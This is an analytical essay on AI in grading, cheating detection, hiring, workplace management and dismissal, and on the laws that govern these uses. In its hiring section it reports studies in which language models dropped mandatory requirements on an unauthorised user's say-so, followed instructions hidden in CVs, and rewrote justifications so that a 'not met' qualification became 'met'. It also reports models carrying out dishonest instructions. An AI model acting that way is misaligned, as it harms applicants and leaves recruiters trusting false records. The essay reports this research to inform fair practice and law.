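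So the state seems to have known roughly where help was needed, but found it harder to provide that help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. Wisconsin withdrew the data in October 2023 while it considered the system's future. Mia Townsend, a student, says in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the scores should have been used to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. Perdomo and colleagues recommend something similar.

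An accurate label can also do harm if teachers expect less of the pupil who has it. A school that uses such scores should limit who sees them, record what help each one led to, and stop producing them if they rarely lead to any. Placing a pupil in a lower set needs even more caution, because she will then be taught less, and her later results may seem to confirm the prediction.

### Accusing a student of using AI

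Suppose a detector reports that Leah's history essay is "98% AI-generated". In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks what the number means. It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that Leah used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. Teachers may well assume the first.

AI detectors' error rates vary widely. Schnell recounts a study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Newer tools can do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT existed and found that they very rarely labelled these as AI, though false alarms were much more common when essays labelled "mixed"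 were also counted. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that the same two tools flagged 8.9% and 14.9% of original texts from 2023 to 2025, though some of those writers may really have used AI. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors and found that professional editing of academic papers raised the scores on some and lowered them on others.

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays at random, a student who writes forty has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the same students are probably flagged repeatedly, because the errors depend on writing style, and a second flag may then look like proof. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering can't solve this, because assessors don't know how each student normally writes. Any detector that judges a single text and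 catches much AI writing must therefore also accuse some honest students whose prose resembles it. The argument doesn't establish how many, and the admissions results suggest that there may be few when a tool flags only text written entirely by AI.

Some accusations of AI use have rested on little evidence. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' work and withheld grades based on its answers. The university later cleared several of the students, while one admitted using it. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) collects complaints about similar accusations from pupils on Reddit, including one who had to explain to teachers and school board members how detectors work. Nobody has checked these posts, so they are evidence that pupils are worried but little evidence of how often such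 accusations happen.

The student's answer matters because a detector's score doesn't show what she did. Leah may have used AI to correct her grammar, which her school may allow, or to write the whole essay. Her score, like the pattern of marks that led to the other student's punishment, would be the same if she were innocent. She can show her drafts, explain why she chose an example, or say that her tutor helped. The person who listens has to understand the rules, know that detectors make mistakes and be free to drop the accusation.

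Garland says that an AI detector's score should never be the sole evidence of misconduct. That is right, but a teacher who adds that the essay "sounds like AI" may be reacting to the same features as the detector, in which case there is still only one piece of evidence. Drafts and a conversation about the essay are more independent, although a frightened pupil may explain her own work poorly.

Without detectors, teachers would rely on hunches, which may be no fairer, and some cheats would get better grades than honest pupils. A school could reduce both problems by having every pupil discuss one piece of work a term, chosen at random, so that nobody would need a detector score to start the conversation.

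### Advice on courses and careers

Chatbots answer questions about study and work at any hour, but their recommendations can depend on who is asking. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that models linked low-income and working-class pupils with less ambitious plans after school than affluent pupils. Models also rated immigrant pupils less favourably when judging who was gifted from very little information. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) put 10,800 queries to three open models, varying the student's nationality, class and gender, and found that they steered students toward elite Western universities. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models' preference for AI can narrow what people study and which careers they consider.

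Human advisers have prejudices too, and a model's are easier to test, since a school can submit the same pupil's details twice and change only the family income. But a popular model can give the same slanted advice to thousands of pupils who never compare what they were told, while a biased adviser affects one school. These studies measured what models recommended and did not follow students to see whether the advice turned out well.

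An adviser's duties to Leah go beyond giving her a plausible list of options. He should ask about things she hasn't thought to mention, such as whether she could afford to live away from home. He should tell her if he has an interest in her choice, as a college does when it recommends its own half-empty courses. If he learns that an entry requirement has changed, he should contact her, and if he was careless, she can complain. A recommender system may also ask good questions, but it has none of these duties. When a school supplies the tool, the school takes them on. When Leah asks a chatbot at home, the school hasn't given the advice, but it could still teach her to check the chatbot's answers and offer her someone to discuss them with.

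### Care, and pupils who have nobody to ask

One argument for leaving all this to people is that teaching depends on care and trust. A teacher who stays behind to help Leah gives up his own time, and she may work harder because she doesn't want to let him down. She may tell him about problems at home because she believes he will do something about them. However well an AI explains algebra, and even if it encourages Leah in the same words, it gives up nothing to help her.

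But many pupils have no such teacher. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars a pupil each year and the Khan Academy programme about $15. Many American schools have several hundred pupils for each counsellor. For a pupil revising alone, the alternative to an AI tutor may be a search engine, and the Cambridge researchers see a place for AI as a "middle option". Some pupils may also find it easier to ask a machine, as the therapy chatbot's users did.

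That reply is convincing for explanations, practice and factual questions. It is weaker for motivation, because struggling pupils, who often have no person to help them, were the least likely to use the AI reading tutor. It is weakest for noticing harm, because a warning doesn't help a child unless an adult acts on it.

According to Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), the British government plans to give AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils, although researchers say the evidence is lacking. Whether that is fair depends largely on what the tutors replace. If they fill hours when those pupils had no help, the pupils lose little by trying them. If schools use them to justify cutting teaching assistants or counsellors, poorer pupils will get software while richer ones keep human support. A ministry could find out which is happening by counting the hours each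 group spends with an adult before and after the tutors arrive.

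## How much of hiring, managing and dismissing can be shared?

When software wrongly places a pupil in a lower set, teachers still see the pupil every day and might notice the mistake. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant usually never meets her. The stage of employment at which software is used therefore matters a good deal.

The company that rejected Daniel for the shift supervisor's job could have used AI to draft the advert, choose who saw it, sort the applications and hold the first interview. If another applicant, Amina, got the job, software could plan her shifts, measure and rate her work, and eventually flag her for dismissal.

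Employers already use software at most of these stages. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier source for the figure that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. In the online experiment reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 75% of participants said AI had evaluated them before, and another 13% weren't sure.

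The best evidence on management comes from an OECD survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). The survey found algorithmic management in 90% of American firms and 79% of European ones, according to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*. But the term covers any software that automates or supports a manager's tasks, including a simple rota program. The OECD lists 15 uses, from planning schedules to punishing poor performance. Tools that evaluate workers were very common only in the United States. Workers may not know what their employer uses. In a union survey, mostly of technology and telecoms staff, 34% couldn't say whether their workplace had such tools, according to UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*.

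Employers usually say that a person makes the final decision. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that AI could safely make that decision alone. But a rejection at the first stage is just as final for the applicant, and often no person reviews it. A manager decided to hire Amina, while hundreds of other applicants may have been rejected without a person deciding.

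### Writing the advert and reading the applications

Employers can share the writing of a job advert with AI at little risk, because a manager can read it before it goes out. She should still choose the requirements herself, since an unnecessary one will exclude people for no reason. It is harder to check who sees the advert. Job platforms learn from clicks and applications, but Zhao and Wei point out that these depend on what the platform has shown people as well as what they want. If a platform never shows Amina supervisor jobs, she can't click on one, and it may keep treating her as uninterested.

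Employers have good reason to use software on the applications themselves, because it can handle so many. Each position in Bommasani and colleagues' data attracted 2,404 applications on average, far more than a recruiter could read properly. But an employer that asks a language model to sort them also has to decide what to ask for. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested how much this choice matters. For each of 14 jobs in India, they invented a CV that met exactly the essential requirements, then made variants by removing up to three essential qualifications or adding up to three desirable ones. Four language models judged the resulting 210 CVs in six ways.

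| What the employer asks the model for | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Shortlist or reject | Responded least to changes in qualifications |
| A grade from 1 to 5 | Responded somewhat more |
| A score from 0 to 100 | Responded most, but a good score for one model was a poor one for another |
| A check of each qualification | Models noticed from 26% to 87% of the missing essential ones |
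| The better of two CVs | Models favoured whichever CV came second |
| A ranking of four CVs | The strongest CV did best when it came last |

For a software engineer's job, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when three essential qualifications were removed from the CV, yet the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. An employer that asks only for a shortlist therefore lets the model decide whether applicants need the essential qualifications. The order of the CVs also affected the choice, so strongly that two of the models were more likely to choose the weaker of two CVs when it came second.

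Roy and colleagues found no overall difference in scores between CVs with surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and CVs with other surnames. But individual scores sometimes differed sharply. With the same two qualifications removed, one CV scored 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Such gaps ran in both directions, so an average over many applicants would hide them. The CVs were artificial and no recruiter took part, so the study can't show how often real applicants miss interviews because of such errors.

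One argument for using AI in hiring is that it has no relatives to favour, but it may obey a manager who does. In one study, when models were given only the hiring rule, they complied 65% of the time with an unauthorised user who told them to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. Spelling out what each user could change cut compliance to about 6%, and marking the user's text as separate from the rules cut it further. Applicants can also try to influence the models by hiding instructions in a CV. Three of the four models often followed these instructions, and one continued to do so despite a warning and similar marking.

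The models' stated reasons didn't reliably reveal the interference. In all 93 cases where a request of this kind reversed a decision, it also introduced a new fault into the justification. In one, the model changed its finding on a qualification from "not met" to "met", so a recruiter who later read the record could conclude that the applicant was qualified. Roy and colleagues recommend keeping exceptions separate from assessments, and say the surrounding application has to enforce who may grant an exception because instructions to the model aren't enough. This is a sensible division of responsibility. A model can judge whether three years in a warehouse count as relevant experience, but only a named person should be able to waive the requirement.

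### When several companies built the tool

An employer may screen applicants using one company's program to extract facts from CVs, another company's model to rank the CVs and a cut-off it sets itself. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) review research and regulation in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* and argue that bias can arise from combining parts that each seem fair.

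The first program might leave a blank when it doesn't recognise a foreign diploma. That does no harm if a person reads the CV. But the ranking model may treat the blank as no qualification and deduct ten points, and the cut-off may then exclude most applicants who trained abroad. The first supplier can say that it made nothing up, and the second that it ranked the data it received. The employer, which set the cut-off before it saw any blanks, may have no access to either program. Sharma and Molamohammadi think that even if everyone cooperated, none of them could see enough to audit the whole system. The parts also change over time, so last year's test may no longer apply.

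It can be hard to say which supplier caused a biased result, but that doesn't excuse the employer for failing to find the bias. The employer can test the entire system without seeing inside any program, by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in where the applicant trained and comparing the results. If the results differ, it can stop using the system or have people read the affected applications while the suppliers argue about the cause. It can also refuse to buy from a supplier that won't help with such tests. The companies need to know which supplier caused the problem to repair it and divide the cost, but the applicant needs an answer only from the company she applied to.

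### AI interviewers and human decisions

AI can also conduct the interview and leave the judgment to people. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and the applicant's score on a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. All the jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

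AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had forecast that they would do worse. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), which reprints the study's summary, reports that 18% more applicants started a job and 17% more were still there after 30 days. These increases are for all applicants, so those who started after an AI interview were about as likely as the others to stay for a month (1.17 ÷ 1.18 is about 0.99). The firm found more people who were good enough, which benefits both the firm and those who got the jobs, but it doesn't seem to have found people who stay longer. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* reports no significant difference in how many people the employer later dismissed.

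eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice chose the AI, perhaps for convenience, since they could book an interview sooner. But about 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, applicants found the voice less natural, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes. Recruiters therefore spent part of the time saved on interviews checking them, which may also be why the checks were meaningful.

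This arrangement almost reverses the one that Kuncel and colleagues' results favour, in which people gather the information and a formula combines it. The experiment doesn't refute those results, because it didn't compare the recruiters' decisions with a formula's. It does suggest that people aren't always needed to gather the information, at least for this kind of job. A customer service worker talks to strangers on the phone all day, so a phone interview is a sample of the work. Amina's job involves calming an argument between two drivers, and nobody knows how well an AI interviewer could judge whether she can do that. The 12% increase in job offers also couldn't happen at a company with a single vacancy.

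Some employers go further and use an algorithm to assess answers that applicants record on a platform, as described in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). The success of Jabarian and Henkel's interviewer doesn't support this practice, because their recruiters judged every applicant. A company that wants the same results should also have recruiters judge every applicant, and it should let applicants choose a human interviewer, because voice agents handle some people's speech badly.

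### The same screening tool at many employers

If one recruiter dislikes Daniel's string of short jobs, Daniel can apply to another company, where the recruiter may not mind. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision, one made for no good reason, doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. But one system can replace thousands of people who each had their own criteria, some good, some bad and some arbitrary. If many employers use the same system, or systems built on the same data, an arbitrary criterion can shut a person out of a broad range of jobs. Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop.

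Something like this may have happened to Kyle Behm, an American whose story Cathy O'Neil tells. Employers repeatedly rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have lowered his score because of a mental health condition.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for the pattern in the records of pymetrics, which used online games to screen applicants for 156 employers. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. It kept each applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who applied for several jobs in a year was usually judged on the same results each time. The data cover about 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022.

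On average, the models advised against 42% of the applications for a job. If the verdicts were independent, about 3% of the people who applied for four jobs would fail every time (0.42⁴), but 10% did. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% failed every time.

The excess rejections at pymetrics don't prove that the shared vendor caused them, because weaker applicants would also do worse with independent recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues try to rule this out by comparing their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented CVs to 108 large American companies, where rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. But those CVs were designed to be about equally appealing, and real applicants aren't, so some of the excess rejections may reflect real differences between people. The comparison shows that correlated rejections aren't inevitable, but it can't show how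 many of them the shared vendor caused.

When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models for the researchers, every one of them passed at least 52. But no one applies for every job. Among the jobs that similar applicants had applied for, a person would have needed to try about 25 to be nearly certain of passing at least once, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

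The strongest reply comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work, because it doesn't change the number of jobs. Suppose two companies each have one vacancy and use the same ranking, with Amina first, Ben second and Daniel third. The first company hires Amina and the second hires Ben. If the second company used a different tool, it might hire Daniel instead of Ben, but one person would still miss out. A shared tool isn't always worse for a particular group, either. If every available tool were extremely biased against some group, using a single tool would be certain to exclude one group entirely. But several moderately good tools can also, by chance, leave all of a group's members without work.

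This is convincing about the number of people left out in one round of hiring, but it matters less to Daniel, who has to go through many rounds. If different recruiters reject different people, the same amount of unemployment can consist of many short spells. If every recruiter rejects the same people, a few may be out of work for years, which damages their savings, health and confidence far more than a month does. Hedden and Raghavan also treat getting through the first stage as worth little unless it leads to a job. But an applicant like Ruth, whose case needs explaining, can explain it only if she gets through that stage.

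When one algorithm shapes many decisions, its effects are easier to find. Bommasani and colleagues could study 156 employers only because one company held the records. Across all jobs together, the models passed 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black pass rate was 90% of the White rate, well above the 80% threshold American regulators use to flag possible discrimination. But when the researchers looked at each job separately, about 11% of the jobs fell below that threshold for Black applicants, and those jobs had received 26% of Black applicants' applications. An employer should therefore ask its vendor for the figures on its own jobs, because a good average across other companies' jobs is weak evidence about them.

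Creel's preferred remedy is for each company to make some of its choices at random. For example, Daniel's company could interview a few applicants drawn by lot from those who score just below the pass mark. The company would lose little, as someone with 58 points is probably no worse than someone with 61, and a person whom every tool scores just below the pass mark would sometimes get an interview. If the company hired some of these applicants, it would also learn how well people it normally rejects perform. Hedden and Raghavan think that a single shared algorithm really does do worse at this kind of exploration, since it tends to favour familiar types of candidate. They suggest combining several different algorithms into one, but aren't sure that companies could do this in practice.

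### Software as assistant, arbiter or manager

Once Amina has the job, she may use software as a tool, pass on its decisions, or take instructions from it. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws this distinction from interviews with 16 American workers in health care, finance and management.

| Role of the AI | Who decides | Who has to answer for it | What workers said they needed |
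|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, such as software that marks up a scan for a doctor | The worker | The worker | Warnings about when the software is unreliable |
| Arbiter, such as software that approves or refuses loans | The software | The worker who faces the customer | Reasons to give the customer, and a way to report unusual circumstances |
| Manager, such as software that assigns shifts | In practice, the software | Any worker who departs from its instructions | A way to see and challenge patterns over time |

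The arbiter role is the worst one for the worker. One banker told the researchers that customers ask her why the system refused them. A loan officer recalled two very similar people who got different answers, and all he could do was apologize. Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority. Amina would be in the same position if software refused her team's requests for leave and she had to tell them. Her company could avoid this by giving her the reasons for each refusal and the power to reverse it. If it won't give her that power, whoever chose the rules should answer her team's complaints.

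When software acts as manager, the formal rules can be misleading. A recruiting director in the study was free to depart from the AI's recommendation, but said that choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending". His software only recommends under the classification used for the essay mark, but in practice it decides unless somebody is willing to argue. Recruiters can come to pass on biased advice in the same way. The health workers in the study had more freedom, because their profession expects them to question the software. But all of the assistants studied were in health care and all of the arbiters in finance, so we can't tell from the interviews how much of the difference comes from the software's role and how much from the industry.

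A shift program can apply the same rule to everyone, while a human manager may give her friends the good shifts. It also keeps a complete record, which should make unfairness easier to prove than it would be from memory. But the record helps only if workers can see it and take it to someone who can change the rule. One worker at a chain restaurant had no way to find out why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar. The study's managers also complained, fairly, that when one person ignores the plan, it disrupts everyone else's work.

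Managers in the OECD survey often thought these tools improved their decisions, but some worried about unclear accountability, logic that was hard to follow and too little protection for workers' health. Unclear accountability seems fairly easy to fix for schedules, because a company can name the person who sets the rules, but it is harder to fix for ratings. Software might count the pallets Amina's shift moves but not the hour she spent teaching a new driver to reverse safely. If a rating affects pay or promotion, a manager who knows the work should write it, using the software's figures as evidence and listening to the worker's explanation of them.

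Workers can also help decide what the software does before their employer introduces it. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design of a new technology. They were able to agree on a version that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs. The experiment was small, and real employers may have less reason to compromise.

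### Setting a goal without giving the order

Managers who delegate to software may also ask for things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which participants could earn more by having a machine cheat for them. They asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a broad goal or train it on examples than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. People giving instructions in ordinary words didn't always ask for more cheating from language models than from human helpers, but the models were much more likely to carry out completely dishonest instructions.

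The experiments used simple tasks for small sums, and a manager has a reputation to lose, but the same danger could arise at work. A warehouse manager who would never order Amina's team to skip their breaks might tell a scheduling program to cut labour costs by 10% without asking how. A human deputy might object to the order or at least mention it to somebody. In the hiring audit, by contrast, three of the four models always obeyed users who had authority to grant exceptions, even when asked to reject an applicant who met every requirement.

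So a company should have managers write down what the software should achieve and what it may not do, such as shorten rest breaks. Anyone who sets it a target should also have to check how it met the target. Otherwise a manager who gives vague instructions can benefit from the software's cheating and have an excuse for it.

### The drivers whom Uber and Ola deactivated

The best-known cases about dismissal by software come from Amsterdam. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court over what Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of London barristers, describes as managing, fining and sacking workers with opaque algorithms. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and those drivers lost much of their income. They asked for their data and an explanation under European data protection law, which gives people extra rights when a decision with serious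 effects is fully automated.

Uber said that the decisions weren't fully automated, because its software only flagged possible fraud and a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. The lower court had accepted this defence, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it because Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures showing that the team contacted drivers after their accounts were blocked and talked to them before deciding their cases.

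The court also rejected Uber's argument that it had to protect its trade secrets. It ordered the company to tell the drivers which factors had counted and how much weight each had, so that they could challenge the decisions. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not done so for two of the drivers. The drivers' union, ADCU, reports the penalties in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. These rulings were about information, so the drivers still had to argue that Uber had been wrong about the fraud.

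The court asked what the reviewers had done and whether they had spoken to the drivers, and concluded that people weren't really deciding. It didn't need to know how the software worked. An employer can ask the same kind of questions about its own staff. If they have reviewed 500 alerts and upheld all 500, either the software never makes mistakes or the staff aren't checking for them.

The first explanation is very unlikely when real fraud is rare. Suppose a company has 30,000 drivers and 1% of them cheat. Its software catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest drivers. It would flag 270 cheats and 297 honest drivers, so more than half of the people facing dismissal would be innocent. Most of those innocent drivers would know something the software didn't, such as why they took a strange route one evening.

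The case for sharing this work is still fairly strong at the start. No team of people could watch millions of trips, software doesn't act on personal grudges, and passengers need protection from dangerous drivers. A company might reasonably let software block an account for a day or two if waiting would put somebody at risk. But a driver whose account is blocked loses money at once, so the company should review the case quickly and pay for the lost days if it finds no fraud. Before the company makes the block permanent, someone with the authority to lift it should show the driver the evidence and listen to the reply.

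A slow and personal process protects Amina more than it protects a driver, because people at the company know her. If software rated her shift the worst in the warehouse, her manager could find out that she had been training three new drivers that month. But that manager might also dislike her and welcome a bad rating to use against her. The company should therefore have someone other than the manager hear her side, and it should record how often such hearings change the result.

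## What does the law reserve for people, and whom does it hold liable?

The Uber drivers won in Amsterdam because the court found that software had in effect dismissed them on its own. If Uber had shown that its risk team really investigated each case, the drivers would have lost the extra rights they relied on, even if the software had wrongly flagged them for fraud.

Lawmakers restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, require a person to oversee or review what the machine does, or hold someone liable when a decision breaks the law. Many countries combine these techniques, but each technique leaves out some people whom an AI system has treated badly.

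### When has a machine decided alone?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law allows it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

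The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person approve automated decisions without really reviewing them. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they endorsed in 2018. Under these, a token check doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an employer can still argue that its reviewer did enough.

A bigger gap opens when one company produces a score and another acts on it, as in the SCHUFA case, which the EU's highest court decided in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA wouldn't disclose in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. On that view the agency owed the applicant no explanation,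 and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

The Court warned of a "lacuna in legal protection", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the Court observed that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it protects people without their having to invoke it.

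Daniel's 54 looks a lot like a SCHUFA score. If he had applied in Germany, and the employer nearly always followed the number the vendor calculated, the vendor would probably have made an automated decision about him. To find out whether it did, Daniel would need to know how often the recruiter interviewed people who scored below 60, and he doesn't. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, it was unclear whether a score counts as a decision at all, and the Court relied on the German court's account of how banks used the scores. The Court didn't say how often a company has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it.

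In February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court also decided what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Saying how different facts about the person would have changed the result may be enough, but a complicated formula or a description of every step is not. An agency that claims trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

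This is close to what Ruth needed from the university that rejected her. A good explanation for Daniel might be that he would have passed if two of his five jobs had been permanent. He would then know what had counted against him and could reply that he had completed every contract. But the right covers only automated decisions as Article 22 defines them, so an employer would owe him less if its recruiter had really weighed the 54 against other things.

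A student could also rely on Article 22 if she lost an honours place because the marking software gave her essay 58 and her teacher approved the mark without reading the essay. Losing the place is plausibly a significant effect, though a poor mark in a weekly quiz usually isn't. She would be challenging how the university made the decision, not its academic judgment.

### Relaxing the restriction

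The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The exceptions would stay broadly the same, but a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The new wording would make it much easier for an employer with 2,000 applicants for one job to argue that it needs to reject most of them by machine. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

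The UK has already gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that have applied since February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions by machine alone on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

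This trade-off isn't necessarily a bad one. Most of the arguments for human judgment that still hold when a machine is accurate support a chance to contest its decision, rather than a requirement that a person decide first. The weakness is that the UK's safeguards apply only where there was no "meaningful human involvement", a term the Act lets ministers clarify in regulations. If Daniel had applied in Leeds, a company that openly let software reject him would owe him a hearing, but a company whose recruiter spent two minutes on his file might persuade a regulator that it owed him nothing, even though it may well have treated him no better.

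Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the right to a hearing on how a decision affects a person, whoever or whatever made it. Several American states have partly done so by covering tools that only influence a human decision.

### How much influence is enough?

A comparison of state laws in the National Law Review, an American legal publication, shows that the thresholds vary widely. The last column shows how each threshold applies to Daniel's rejection.

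| Law | When it applies | Start date | Would it cover Daniel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | January 2027 | Only if the recruiter's part was too slight to count |
| California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) | The employer relies solely or primarily on the software to discipline or dismiss | July 2027 | No, because he was never an employee |
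| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | The technology is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision | October 2026 | Very probably |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The technology "materially influences" a consequential decision | January 2027 | Very probably |
| California's civil rights rules | The technology merely helps with an employment decision | October 2025 | Yes, but they forbid only unlawful discrimination |

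Colorado's law replaces an AI law that the state passed in 2024 and never put into effect. Employers must tell applicants when they encounter the technology, and must send a notice within 30 days of an adverse decision. Applicants can see and correct inaccurate data about them, and can ask for a meaningful human review and reconsideration. This would help Daniel, because someone would have to consider his reply about fixed-term contracts even though a recruiter had already signed his rejection. But the company may have filled the job by then. Colorado's attorney general is drafting rules to implement the law. The rules would be more useful to applicants if they required employers to put anyone whose review succeeds into the next round of interviews.

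A threshold low enough to cover every tool that has any influence also has a drawback, because companies must then send notices about calendars and spelling checkers, and people stop reading the notices. The phrases "substantial factor" and "materially influences" are meant to avoid this, but neither is precise. A company could reasonably disagree with a regulator about whether software that only sorts CVs by date has influenced a rejection.

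### The No Robo Bosses Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill the year before. The Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and helps or replaces human judgment. An employer may not rely *solely* on such software to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies *primarily* on it, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

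Suppose Amina works in California, and software that counts pallets rates her shift the worst in the warehouse. The Act would not let the company dismiss her on the rating alone, but it lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. The reviewer would find the pallet counts correct, because the software's mistake was to leave out the new drivers Amina was training. The Act also mentions better evidence, such as witness interviews and peer reviews, but the employer can choose which evidence to use. A reviewer who has heard about the training would have to reject the rating as incomplete, but one who never speaks to Amina can truthfully report that the numbers match.

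The difference between "solely" and "primarily" will also cause arguments. As another article in the National Law Review points out, the Act doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer will usually have something else in the file, such as an old warning, and can say that the rating was one factor among several. The Act partly deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. Once somebody shows that the employer used such software for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to show that it did not primarily rely on the software, or that it followed the rules.

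That is the Act's best feature, but the worker first has to find out about the software. An employer must send a written notice, and describe the worker's own data on request, only when it has relied primarily on the software. An employer that convinces itself it has not done so sends no notice, and the worker may never know there was anything to dispute.

The penalties are also small. A violation carries a $500 penalty, about half a week's pay for someone who earns $50,000 a year. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act, and courts can also award punitive damages and legal costs. According to a third article in the National Law Review, employees can't sue for their own lost wages or distress, although they can use a separate California statute to seek penalties on the state's behalf. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions,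 shows that earlier drafts let workers sue for damages and covered "deactivation", platforms' term for closing a driver's account. Legislators removed both provisions, so California's law does little for drivers in the position of those who sued Uber.

The Act treats school districts as employers, so from July 2027 a district may not dismiss a teacher solely because software rated her badly. The Act doesn't cover the district's decisions about pupils.

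### Requiring oversight of the whole system

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates AI systems whether or not they decide alone. It classifies certain uses as high-risk. In education these include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assigning people to a level of education and watching for cheating in tests. In employment they include targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, monitoring performance, and informing decisions on promotion and dismissal. These lists cover nearly every tool in the examples of Daniel, Amina and the student with the 58.

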